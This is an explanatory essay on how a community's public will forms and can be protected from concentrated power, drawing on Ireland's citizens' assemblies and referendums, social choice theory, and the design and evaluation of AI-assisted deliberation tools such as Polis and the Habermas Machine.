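# How public will forms in a community, and how a community can protect it when power is highly concentrated

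## How a public will forms, from private opinion to binding decision

A community's public will is what its members want on a shared question after they have formed views, expressed them and combined them by a procedure they accept. It differs from public opinion, which binds nobody. A survey may show that most people want a law changed, but this becomes a public will only when an accepted procedure turns their wishes into a decision, and it has force only if officials must then act on it. Philosophers have disputed what a public will consists of since the eighteenth century, and economists and political scientists have disputed since the 1950s whether any voting method can identify it.

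A private opinion becomes a binding decision through four stages. In formation, people develop a view through their own experience and through family, church, newspapers, parties and quarrels with neighbours. In expression, they state it, whether at a kitchen table, on a march or on a ballot paper. Aggregation combines the stated views into one decision, usually by counting. Enforcement makes power-holders carry out that decision. In practice, these stages repeat and occur out of order, but it helps to distinguish them because problems at each stage need different remedies. A free press doesn't fix a rigged count, for example, and a government can still ignore an honest one.

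All four come under strain when power concentrates, that is, when a few people can decide for many without their consent or cooperation. Rulers have usually needed the cooperation of workers, soldiers, officials and others. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, argue that artificial intelligence could weaken this dependence if it automates labour, armed forces and law enforcement. Ireland went through the stages under easier conditions between 2016 and 2018. It was a small democracy with competing parties and a minority government, deciding a question that its politicians had avoided for decades.

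### A question that parliament avoided

In 1983 Irish voters wrote a near-total ban on abortion into their constitution. The Eighth Amendment, which became Article 40.3.3, acknowledged that the unborn had a right to life equal to the mother's. It passed by 66.9% to 33.1% after an unusually bitter campaign (Elkink, Farrell and colleagues, 2020, *The Death of Conservative Ireland?*).

Public opinion shifted after that vote. Weekly Mass attendance was 90% in 1973 and 30% among the voters Elkink and colleagues surveyed outside polling stations in 2018. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that a risk of suicide could justify an abortion, and voters twice refused to reverse that ruling, by a wide margin the same year and a narrow one in 2002. Thousands of women a year went abroad, mostly to England, for abortions that were a crime at home. Polls showed the change in attitudes, but party leaders, who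 remembered the earlier campaigns, were slow to act on it.

They could move slowly because only the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, can call the referendum needed to amend the constitution, and citizens cannot force a vote by petition. In *The Irish Referendum on Abortion*, the legal scholar Fiona de Londras (2018) credits decades of activism with breaking this blockage by obliging nearly every party to address the Eighth Amendment by the 2016 election. The election produced no clear winner. Katherine Zappone, an independent member of parliament who had campaigned for repeal, joined the new cabinet, and the government's programme promised a citizens' assembly on the amendment. Many campaigners, including de Londras, were sceptical because parliament could gather the facts and propose a referendum by itself.

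### Ninety-nine citizens

A citizens' assembly is a body of people chosen by lot to mirror the population, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. The Oireachtas asked for 99 members reflecting the census in age, gender, social class and region. Mary Laffoy, the Supreme Court judge who chaired the assembly, later explained its methods to a parliamentary committee in a statement published by the Oireachtas (2017). The polling company Red C set detailed demographic quotas and recruited people to fill them, so the selection was a lottery within quotas. Laffoy claimed only as much representativeness as a sample of 99 allows. In a simple random sample of that size, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

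The members met over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017. Laffoy had hoped to finish in four but added a fifth so that nobody would have to vote in a hurry. The programme covered the existing law, then foetal abnormalities, rape and the experience of women who had travelled to Britain. Twenty-five experts gave evidence over some 80 hours. Laffoy chose them for their impartiality, except on ethics, where advocates of each side spoke after a neutral overview. The members also heard the stories of six women affected by the amendment and questioned 17 advocacy groups. The public sent in more than 13,000 submissions, far too many to read, so the secretariat drew a random sample for discussion.

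The members then helped settle the wording of their ballot papers and voted in secret, and a former returning officer supervised the count. The Citizens' Assembly (2017) published the results. Members voted 79 to 12 against keeping Article 40.3.3 as it was. They voted 50 to 39 to replace or amend it rather than delete it, and 51 to 38 for the new text to give parliament explicit power to legislate on abortion. On the law itself, 64% favoured access to abortion without a required reason. Of those members, 48% chose a time limit of 12 weeks, 44% chose 22 weeks, and 8% wanted no limit.

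These results went well beyond anything the large parties had proposed. In 2016 those parties agreed on little more than allowing abortion in cases of rape, incest and fatal abnormality. Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government* reported that the Pro Life Campaign called the assembly a "farce" that had abandoned balance. The charge has some basis, since the chair made the final decision on which speakers and groups the members heard. But the assembly put its papers and transcripts online, so anyone who suspected a slanted programme could check the evidence session by session.

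### From recommendation to law

Laffoy told the committee that the assembly's recommendations were "just that", and that it should not usurp elected members. The committee, made up of members of both houses, held its own hearings and votes. On 18 October 2017 it agreed by 15 to 3 that the article should not be kept in full, according to the Oireachtas' *Options for Constitutional Change* (2017). The Irish Post's *Ireland's Eighth Amendment Committee votes in favour of legalising unrestricted terminations* reports closer votes later, with 14 to 6 for repeal and 12 to 5, with four abstentions, for abortion on request up to 12 weeks. The committee could not bind anyone either, and its members stressed that they could not compel the government, according to The Irish Times' *Oireachtas committee on Eighth Amendment publishes 40-page report*.

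The proposal changed at each step. The committee's column below is based on the Oireachtas' *Article 40.3.3 should be repealed simpliciter* (2017) and on de Londras, who also describes the government's scheme.

| Issue | Assembly, April 2017 | Committee, December 2017 | Government, March 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional text | Replace with a power to legislate | Delete, with no replacement | Replace with a one-sentence power to legislate |
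| Abortion without a stated reason | 64% in favour, split over the time limit | Up to 12 weeks | Up to 12 weeks, after a three-day wait |
| Health of the woman | Any risk to health (78%) | Any risk to health | After 12 weeks, only a risk of serious harm |
| Serious but non-fatal foetal abnormality | Lawful (80%) | Not lawful | Not lawful |
| Social and economic reasons as a ground | Lawful (72%) | Not recommended | Not included |

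Most of the changes were towards caution, and the cabinet alone introduced the three-day wait. De Londras concludes that the assembly mediated between activists and wary politicians, so the country got less than campaigners had asked for but more than parliament would have offered unprompted. She also argues that politicians controlled the final text throughout. The table supports her account, though on the constitutional wording the government set aside its own parliamentary committee's recommendation and returned to something close to what the 99 had recommended.

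The referendum took place on 25 May 2018. Elkink and colleagues describe a campaign centred on women's health and women's own accounts, very unlike that of 1983. The campaign seems to have changed few minds. Red C's polls during 2018 put Yes at 70% on average among decided voters, and the result was 66.4%. The official count, in referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Thirty-sixth Amendment of the Constitution Bill 2018*, was 1,429,981 votes to 723,632, nearly the reverse of the 1983 result, on a turnout of 64.13%. In the exit poll, 87% of voters under 25 said Yes, compared with 30% of those over 75.

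The vote removed the constitutional obstacle, but legalisation still required an act of parliament, which passed in December 2018. Services began in January 2019. Enforcing the result was straightforward because ministers had published their scheme before polling day, so the public knew what they had promised. A minority government that failed to act on a two-to-one result would have had to answer for it in parliament and, soon afterwards, at an election.

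### March 2024: the same route, the opposite result

Another Irish assembly, on gender equality, met in 2020 and 2021. Its recommendations included that the constitution protect families not founded on marriage, and that a gender-neutral clause on care replace the passage about women's duties in the home. The government put two amendments to voters. In IrishCentral's summary, the first would have recognised "other durable relationships" beside marriage as a basis of the family, and the second would have committed the state to "strive" to support care within families. Every party in parliament except the socially conservative Aontú supported them, according to International IDEA (2024), an intergovernmental body that supports democracy.

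Voters rejected both on 8 March 2024: 67.69% voted against the family amendment and 73.93% against the care amendment. In a list of defeated Irish referendums compiled by the state broadcaster RTÉ (2024), the care vote has the highest No share, followed by a 2015 proposal to let 21-year-olds run for president and then the family vote. All three proposals grew out of recommendations by deliberative bodies. The 2015 proposal came from the Constitutional Convention, a mixed forum of citizens and politicians that had also recommended same-sex marriage. Voters approved same-sex marriage on the same day they rejected the lower age limit for presidential candidates.

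The reasons the 2024 proposals failed are less clear. Voters never saw the assembly's care proposal, so the result may not mean that the assembly had moved away from the public. The assembly had wanted to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care inside and outside the home, but the government's proposal used the weaker word "strive". Critics also found the wording vague. Time was short as well. The Electoral Commission's *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* (2024) dates the government's approval of the proposals to 7 December 2023, three months before the vote, whereas eleven months passed between the abortion assembly's report and the abortion referendum. Turnout was 44.4%, some twenty points lower than in 2018. Leo Varadkar, then prime minister, said in DW's *Ireland* (2024) that it had been the government's job to convince a majority and that it had failed.

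On any of these readings, an assembly's view is an estimate of what a cross-section of the country would think after several weekends of hearing evidence. It is not yet the public's view, because the rest of the country has not gone through the same process.

### Rousseau, Habermas and the common interest

Whether the 99 members or the two million voters came closer to the public will depends on what one means by it. Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave the most influential early answer in *The Social Contract* (1762). He distinguished the will of all, which is the sum of what people want for themselves, from the general will, which aims at the common interest. Suppose a town votes on the route of a new road. If each shopkeeper votes for the route past his own door, the count gives the will of all. If each votes for the route he thinks best for the town, the count can give the general will, even though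 the ballot paper may be the same.

Rousseau thought factions were the great danger. Once people vote as members of a bloc, he argued, there are in effect only as many voters as blocs, and when one bloc outweighs all the rest, its private interest passes for the general will. This is an early description of how concentrated power distorts the aggregation of votes. A well-known weakness of his theory is that if the general will can differ from what people vote for, somebody may claim to know it better than they do. Rulers who shut down elections have often spoken in the name of the people's true interest.

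The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas shifted the focus from the content of the public will to the process that forms it. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he described an informal track and a formal one. On the informal track, people notice problems and argue about them in associations, churches, newspapers and private conversation, but they can't make decisions. Parliaments and courts do that on the formal track. In his account, a decision is legitimate if opinion from the informal track can reach the formal one, through channels he compared to sluices, and if officials have to respond to the reasons behind that opinion. Officials handle most business among themselves in ordinary times, but in a crisis people outside these institutions can force an issue onto the agenda.

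Ireland before 2018 fits this model closely. Activists and women who spoke publicly about travelling abroad worked on the informal track for decades while parliament resisted change, and the assembly served as a sluice, carrying public opinion into the formal process. The 2024 votes fit less well. Opinion again went through the proper channels, but most voters did not recognise the resulting text as theirs. Habermas also knew that influence can run the other way, when governments, parties or large firms use their money and media access to manufacture the opinion they then claim to respond to. His test therefore requires asking who started a public debate and who paid for it, as well as whether one took place.

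### When majorities contradict each other

Sincere, well-informed citizens must still combine their views, which creates a difficulty that neither Rousseau nor Habermas resolves. For example, three imaginary voters might each rank the options of keeping, amending and repealing the Irish article.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Keep | Amend | Repeal |
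| Brendan | Amend | Repeal | Keep |
| Ciara | Repeal | Keep | Amend |

Ciara's ranking is unusual but not foolish. She wants the article gone, but if it stays, she prefers a clear rule to a compromise text that judges would have to interpret.

If majorities decide between the options two at a time, keep beats amend with the votes of Anna and Ciara, amend beats repeal with those of Anna and Brendan, and repeal beats keep with those of Brendan and Ciara. Each voter has a consistent ranking, but the group's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. If the chair pits two options against each other and then sets the winner against the third, the option that enters last always wins. A chair who knows the three rankings can therefore get any result she wants, without changing anyone's mind, by introducing that option last.

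The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that no voting rule removes the problem entirely. He looked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking and meets three further conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must prefer it too. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. And no single person may dictate the result. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule can meet all these requirements. Not every election goes wrong, but every rule will fail one of the requirements for some set of opinions, so a community has to choose which failure it can live with.

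In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the American political scientist William Riker concluded that "the will of the people" has no fixed meaning and that elections serve only the modest but valuable purpose of letting voters remove officials. Different fair-looking rules can pick different winners from the same ballots, and when majority preferences form a cycle, politicians can steer the outcome by controlling the agenda or adding a new option. An observer who sees only the result can seldom tell whether this happened. If Riker is right, no ruler can claim to embody the people's will, but citizens also can't complain that a ruler has defied it, unless the ruler refuses to leave after losing an election.

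Critics have contested both the history and the inference. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie re-examined the historical cases in which Riker had found cycles and manipulation and argued that hardly any held up. The reply most relevant to citizens' assemblies is John Dryzek and Christian List's *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (2003). Arrow's result depends on admitting every conceivable combination of rankings, but Dryzek and List argued that discussion can change which combinations occur. People who talk an issue through may come to agree on what it is about, even if they still disagree about the answer.

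The three voters can escape the circle without giving up their first choices. Suppose discussion persuades all of them that the issue is how far the law should move from the existing ban, so that amend lies between keep and repeal. Ciara still wants repeal most, but she now ranks amend second because it is closer to repeal. Amend then beats keep with the votes of Brendan and Ciara, and beats repeal with the votes of Anna and Brendan, so the circle is gone. Economists call such rankings single-peaked, meaning that each person has a favourite point on a common line and likes the other options less the further they lie from it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that under this condition the middle voter's favourite defeats every alternative.

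This reasoning applies roughly to the Irish assembly's figures on time limits. From strictest to most permissive, 36% of members did not support abortion without a stated reason, about 31% wanted it up to 12 weeks, 28% up to 22 weeks and 5% without limit. Fewer than a third preferred 12 weeks, but the middle member was in that group. If members ranked the limits by distance from their favourite, 12 weeks would therefore have beaten each of the other positions in a straight vote. Parliament also settled on 12 weeks. The ballot papers did not ask for full rankings, so the assumption cannot be checked, but it is a natural one for time limits. It is less safe for the vote on constitutional wording, where a member could easily have had preferences like Ciara's.

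Some evidence suggests that deliberation works as Dryzek and List supposed. In deliberative polls, a random sample of people answers the same questions before and after discussing an issue. List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean reported in 2013 that participants in these polls moved closer to single-peaked rankings, and that the shift was larger on issues that had received little public attention. Abortion in Ireland had already received a lot of attention, so the gain there may have been small. Discussion can also reveal a second dimension of an issue that nobody had considered, which makes cycles more likely again. A weaker form of Riker's warning therefore still holds. A majority result deserves more trust when the voters shared an understanding of the question and no interested party controlled the order of the votes.

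### Views that people keep to themselves

All of these arguments rest on the assumption that people say what they think. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran studied what happens when they do not. He used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's wants under social pressure. A person weighs the discomfort of lying against the risk of speaking out, which falls as more people speak out. Each person therefore has a threshold, the share of open dissenters at which they will join in.

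Kuran's article on the revolutions of 1989, *Now Out of Never* (1991), describes ten people with different thresholds for joining a protest. The first will protest alone, the second and third only once 20% of the group are protesting, and the others at 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100%. The first person protests, which makes 10%, and nobody follows. But if the second person's threshold drops to 10%, she joins, which makes 20% and brings in the third. The third brings in the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Public opinion has reversed with hardly any change in private opinion. Neither the government nor the opposition could have predicted this, because neither could see the thresholds. Kuran uses this to explain why the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone, including the people who brought it about.

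Secret ballots are the oldest remedy for hidden opinions. They let people express a view without suffering for it, and the announced count makes the result common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. The Irish assembly had good reason to vote in secret. But pollsters had recorded the shift in Irish opinion well before politicians acted on it, which suggests that Ireland's long delay came more from who had the power to call a vote than from people hiding their views.

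### Fishkin's trilemma

Voting and discussion each supply something the other lacks, but James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed the deliberative poll, has argued that it is very hard to give everybody both. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes his trilemma as a conflict between three goals: political equality, where every voice counts the same; participation, where as many people as possible take part; and deliberation, where people consider the issue with care. A mass vote achieves equality and participation, but most voters have not studied the question. An open online forum can combine participation with deliberation, but organised interests and people with time to spare dominate it. A small random sample that meets for several weekends is equal and deliberative but leaves out nearly everybody. Software that searches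 for agreement among very large groups is meant to ease this trade-off.

Ireland dealt with the trilemma by having 99 people deliberate first and 2.16 million vote afterwards. The arrangement depends on whether the assembly's thinking reached the voters in any form, and the best evidence on that is the exit poll. Elkink and colleagues asked voters three factual questions about the assembly. Each additional correct answer was associated with about 40% higher odds of voting Yes, even among people of similar age, religion, party and attitude to abortion. Trust in the assembly made no measurable difference.

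They read this as a sign that deliberation made voters readier to leave the status quo. The finding is suggestive, but it rests on 771 respondents surveyed at one point in time, and people who already leaned towards Yes may have followed the assembly more closely. One question also asked whether the assembly had included only supporters of repeal. A No voter who had accepted the charge of bias would get that wrong, so a low score probably reflected hostility to the assembly as well as ignorance of it. When the researchers counted unanswered questions as wrong answers, the coefficient fell by about half, though it remained statistically significant. The assembly may well have helped to inform the country, but its effect on what politicians were willing to put to a vote is much better documented.

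### Where concentrated power can intervene

During formation, whoever controls the channels through which people learn about the world can shape what those people come to want, which Stead and Hobbs class as epistemic and ideological disempowerment. Surveillance and fear of reprisal can suppress expression until each dissenter believes she is alone. During aggregation, the people who write the question, set the order of the votes or control the count can get the result they prefer without changing anyone's opinion. At enforcement, rulers who no longer need their citizens' work, taxes or obedience can leave the decision formally in place but ignore it.

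## Polis and the Habermas Machine: software that searches for agreement

The Irish assembly could discuss only a sample of what the public sent in. Software can take in far more, and two systems use different methods to find points a group might agree on. Polis, a free online tool from the early 2010s, collects votes on short statements and picks out the ones that opposing camps support. The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built and tested in 2023, uses what each participant has written to draft statements the group might support. Both work mainly at the aggregation stage, and neither can make a government act on the result.

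### Votes, a map and a score

A Polis conversation starts with a question and a few statements from the organisers. Participants vote agree, disagree or pass on one statement at a time, and they can add short statements for others to vote on. There is no reply button, so someone who dislikes a statement can vote against it or write a better one, but cannot argue with its author.

The votes form a large table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and many cells stay empty because few people see every statement. Two thousand people and 200 statements make 400,000 cells, too many for anyone to read, so Polis uses principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. It keeps the top two and plots each person as a point on a flat map, so that people who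 vote alike are close together. A clustering program then sorts the points into a few opinion groups, without using age, party or income. It assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

Polis then looks for statements that do well in every group. If N members of a group have voted on a statement and A of them agreed, Polis estimates the group's rate of agreement as (A + 1) / (N + 2). The added numbers, known as smoothing, keep a few early votes from looking like unanimity, so two agreements out of two count as 75%. Polis multiplies the rates from all the groups to get the statement's score. Ranking statements by support across groups that usually disagree, rather than by total support, is called bridging. The social media platform X uses a version of it to decide which user-written corrections to attach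 to a post.

Suppose a conversation has a group of 80 people and a group of 20, and everyone votes on both of these statements.

| Statement | Group of 80 | Group of 20 | Total support | Product of smoothed rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 agree (90%) | 4 agree (20%) | 76 of 100 | 0.89 × 0.23 = 0.20 |
| B | 48 agree (60%) | 12 agree (60%) | 60 of 100 | 0.60 × 0.59 = 0.35 |

Statement A easily wins an ordinary count, but Statement B wins on the product because the low rate in the small group lowers A's score.

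The product does not guarantee a majority in every group. A third statement with 95% support in the large group and 40% in the small one would score 0.38 and beat B. The score also gives each group the same weight whatever its size, so one member of the small group affects the result about four times as much as one member of the large group. This weighting is intentional, but it gives anyone able to open twenty accounts an incentive to do so and vote the same way with all of them. If the clustering treats those accounts as a group, their owner can give almost any statement a low score by voting against it.

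The score can also protect a minority only if that minority shows up as a cluster. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to bridging scores in general and proposes a rule that protects any set of voters, whether or not a program has identified them as a group. Polis analyzes only votes, not the reasons behind them, and it can find a compromise only if a participant has already submitted it.

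### Uber in Taiwan, 2015

The best-known use of Polis followed a crisis of trust in Taiwan. In the spring of 2014, students occupied the legislature for more than three weeks to protest a trade agreement with China. At the end of that year, Jaclyn Tsai, a government minister, asked volunteer programmers from the civic group g0v to build a way for the public to discuss new laws. The result was vTaiwan, a process that combined online consultation with public meetings.

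In the summer of 2015 vTaiwan took up Uber, whose drivers were carrying passengers without the licences and insurance required of taxi drivers. The opinion map showed camps for and against the company. Over the following weeks participants wrote statements that both camps could support, about insurance, safety and fair conditions for all drivers. They agreed almost unanimously with one statement, that the government should use the occasion to push the taxi industry towards Uber's quality of service. Officials, Uber and taxi associations then discussed the results at a meeting that anyone could watch online.

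In 2016 the transport ministry created a new class of taxi that passengers book through an app and that need not be yellow. The new rules closely followed the consultation. They opened the market to app-based services without exempting them from the duties of taxi firms, and they did not legalise Uber's existing model. Parliament sharply raised the fines for unlicensed transport, and Uber suspended its service in February 2017, then returned two months later in partnership with licensed car-rental companies.

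The government was free to ignore vTaiwan's results. No statute gave the process a role, and ministries decided whether to bring it a question and whether to turn an agreed statement into a rule. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped to set it up, told MIT Technology Review in 2018 that this was its great flaw. The Irish assembly could not bind ministers either, but a referendum followed it. vTaiwan's participants had chosen themselves and were a tiny part of a population of 23 million, so a minister who disliked a result could fairly have said that it did not represent the country. On Uber, the ministry needed a way out of a dispute between two industries, and the consultation supplied one. The case shows only that software can help a willing government.

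### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

In Polis, someone has to write the statement that opposing groups can agree on. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, used language models to write such statements. They named their system after Jürgen Habermas and modelled it on a mediator who meets each party privately before making a proposal to all of them.

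A typical group has five members, who never talk to each other. Each member spends five minutes writing an opinion, averaging 65 words, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A large language model drafts 16 candidate statements for the group. A second, smaller model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the statements. The program then holds an election with the predicted rankings as ballots and keeps the winning statement.

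The system repeats this procedure until it has a small set of winners, four according to Chooi and colleagues. The participants rank these, and the same voting rule selects the group's first statement. Each member privately writes a critique of it. The models use the opinions, the first statement and the critiques to write revised candidates. The members rank the new set, then choose between the first winner and the revised one. The round takes about 15 minutes. If each of the four initial finalists comes from 16 drafts, the system writes 64 drafts and eliminates 60 of them before any person votes.

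The German mathematician Markus Schulze devised the voting rule. It compares the candidates in pairs, and a candidate that beats every other by a majority wins outright. The rule is most useful when majorities run in a circle, as they did for the three imaginary Irish voters. Among nine voters, for example, 7 might prefer keep to amend, 6 amend to repeal, and 5 repeal to keep. Schulze's rule looks at chains of victories and rates each chain by the smallest majority in it. The chain from keep to repeal by way of amend rates 6, while repeal's direct victory over keep rates only 5, so keep ranks above repeal. Keep also ranks above amend, because its direct victory rates 7 and the chain from amend back to keep rates 5, so keep wins. In effect the rule disregards the narrowest majority in the circle. Like every rule that Arrow's theorem covers, it has to give up one of Arrow's conditions. Under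 Schulze's rule, the group's ranking of two options can depend on how people rank a third.

Tessler and colleagues chose Schulze's rule for its independence of clones, which means that exact copies of a statement make no difference to the outcome. A language model that drafts 16 statements may well produce ten that are nearly the same. Under a simple count of first choices, those ten would split their supporters' votes and let an unpopular statement win.

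### What the British experiments found

The researchers ran experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom and registered their sample sizes and main analyses in advance. Most participants came from an online crowdsourcing platform and were not representative of the population, though a separate group of 200 was.

To compare the machine with people, the team formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random as mediator. The mediators received instructions on writing group statements and a bonus for each one that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The lead is small but statistically significant, and participants also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for their greater length. But the human mediators were amateurs, and this experiment had no round of critiques,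 so we can't infer how the machine would do against a professional mediator who can talk to the parties and ask them questions.

A panel of 155 outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The critiques improved the text. Across three large samples, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of choices. People might simply have liked whatever came later, so the team ran another test. Participants wrote critiques, then compared statements from a version of the machine that had received the critiques with statements from a version that had not. They ranked the statements written with the critiques higher.

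Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller camp's share from the larger camp's, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 and an even split scores 0. After deliberation, the score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five where everybody takes a side, one person joining the larger side raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise equals roughly one such change in every five discussions. In one of the samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In another 75 groups, participants only read and rated one another's opinions, without mediation, and division did not change.

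This last comparison is the best evidence that the group statement has an effect beyond exposure to other opinions. The statement may not need to come from a machine, though, since an exploratory analysis found that views converged to a similar degree in the rounds where the human mediator's statement had won.

The team checked whether the Habermas Machine was simply writing down what most people think, as a mediator seeking approval might. They converted every opinion and group statement into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then placed each text on a line from "agree" to "disagree" to estimate how much the minority's opinions had contributed to each statement. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, this rose to 0.36, somewhat more than their share of the group. On balance, though,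 minorities lost supporters to the majority. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority in 20% to 26%.

The 200 representative participants took part in a "virtual citizens' assembly" of three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Every participant discussed the same nine questions, and opinion moved in a common direction on five.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
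|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The statistical evidence for a shift is strong on prisons and asylum and weaker on the other three issues. Views on Brexit did not move. Four of the five shifts were towards positions that British voters associate with the left, so it matters whether the model pushed people there. The researchers tested whether groups moved further when the machine's statements leaned towards a position, and found no significant link. The estimated effect was positive, though, and a sample of this size could have missed a modest effect.

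These three hours fell short of a full citizens' assembly. Unlike the Irish members, the British participants heard no experts, and the machine could not check facts, so a false belief shared by several participants could end up in the group's statement. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the machine only as one part of a larger process.

### Three voters against seven

The finding about minority weight is an average over many groups, so it doesn't guarantee protection for a particular minority in a particular case. Chooi and colleagues base their objection on this, arguing that Schulze's rule is majoritarian because a statement that beats all others by even the slimmest majority must win, however much everyone else detests it.

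Suppose ten voters rank ten statements, and seven put statement A first while three put it last. A beats each of the other nine by 7 to 3, so Schulze's rule selects it. Because rankings don't record how strongly anyone feels, the result would be the same if the three considered A an insult and the seven liked their second choice almost as much.

Chooi and colleagues would replace this standard with the proportional veto core, an idea that the French economist Hervé Moulin published in 1981. It lets every coalition of voters reject roughly the same share of the statements as its share of the voters. A coalition with a share t of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer the same other statements to it, and those make up more than 1 − t of all the statements. The core consists of every statement that no coalition can block.

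In the example, the three dissenters have t = 0.3, so to block a statement they must all prefer a set of more than 70% of the statements to it. They prefer the nine other statements, or 90%, to A, so they can block it. Two dissenters could also block A, because they would need more than 80%. One dissenter could not, because he or she would need more than 90%. The other seven people have a larger veto, so the winner has to be a statement that neither side ranks too near the bottom. A finite list always contains at least one such statement.

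A simple procedure is very likely to find a statement that is in the core or close to it. The program draws a large sample of statements, then picks voters at random, one after another. Each voter strikes out the remaining statement they like least, until only one is left. Chooi and colleagues prove that the number of statements and voters needed depends on the desired precision, not on the size of the population, so the method would work as well for a country as for a town. Halving the permitted error requires about four times as many of each.

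They tested voting rules on six American political topics, using voters that a language model simulated from written descriptions of imaginary people. For each winning statement, they calculated the share of voters one would have to disregard in every coalition before no coalition could block it, so the ideal is zero. On abortion, the average was 0.0008 for a veto-based rule, 0.011 for Schulze's rule, 0.061 for a statement chosen at random and 0.087 for a count of first choices. The average for Schulze's rule was more than ten times that for the veto rule, but only about one percentage point from the ideal. The objection therefore seems to concern rare and serious cases more than everyday ones. A community that fears domination by a majority has reason to care about rare cases. Nobody has yet repeated the test with real people deliberating through the machine.

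The veto core has its own weakness, which is that whoever chooses the pool of statements can change how much power a coalition has. Suppose the organisers replace four of the ten statements with copies of A. The three dissenters now prefer only five statements to all five versions of A. That is 50% of the pool, well short of the 70% they need, so at least one version survives. Schulze's rule avoids this problem because it ignores exact copies. Chooi and colleagues accept that participants must find the source of the statements broadly acceptable. One option they suggest is to draw voters at random and write a statement from each one's point of view.

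The DeepMind team has not answered this objection directly, but in their 2026 paper Tessler and colleagues describe the voting rule as a replaceable part, which a community could change to give minorities more weight. The choice of rule matters because, in their tests, the simulated election contributed more to people's approval of the statements than any other component.

### Acceptable wording and shared reasoning

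Other critics object to the goal of agreement itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise agreement may work against deliberation. On Volpe's reading, Habermas never wanted discussion organised to end in consensus. People deliberate when they give each other reasons and remain free to reject them. A machine that searches thousands of sentences for one that everybody will approve may find wording that hides the conflict. For instance, most British voters might endorse "immigration should be fair and well managed" without getting any closer to knowing how many people to admit.

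*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) approaches the problem by measuring how consistently a group reasons, using an index that political scientists developed. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as "the state has a duty to future generations", and rank a few policies. For every pair of people, the researchers calculate how similar their considerations are and how similar their policy preferences are. If two people share most considerations but rank the policies in opposite orders, at least one of them has probably not connected their considerations to their ranking. The index equals 1 minus twice the average gap between the two similarities. Two people who disagree about policy can still score high if that disagreement matches their disagreement about what is important.

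Flechtner reviews 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents were as polite as people and as good at giving reasons, but the index rose only a little, and more on practical questions than on ethical ones. The agents began with about a third of the diversity of human assemblies and moved further apart as they deliberated, whereas human members usually move closer together.

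Flechtner counts the Habermas Machine among the systems whose designers assume that language models can reliably combine many perspectives. His evidence applies to the machine only indirectly, because people supply the opinions, critiques and final votes. If a model combines the opinions badly, participants can say so in their critiques and vote the draft down. But they cannot easily notice when the model has failed to draft a better compromise.

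The evidence is more damaging for systems that leave people out. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents interview their users to learn their views and then deliberate for them, with Schulze's rule again choosing the winner. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than opinions that followed an interview on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same words. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but it suggests that when the user is absent, the agent's opinion reflects the model's usual view of the subject instead.

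Tessler and colleagues partly answer Volpe's objection in the 2026 paper. They say that the machine's statements are proposals for people to criticise, amend or reject, never decisions. Common ground in their sense can be a statement of what the group agrees on and where it still differs, which then sets the agenda for a vote or a negotiation. It need not be a consensus on policy. They also report that participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never felt pressure to adopt one. They concede that people who never meet have little chance to build trust or empathy, and they leave open whether a policy needs those things to last. But private mediation also spares people the fear of speaking up in front of others, which matters a good deal if Kuran is right about how often people hide their views.

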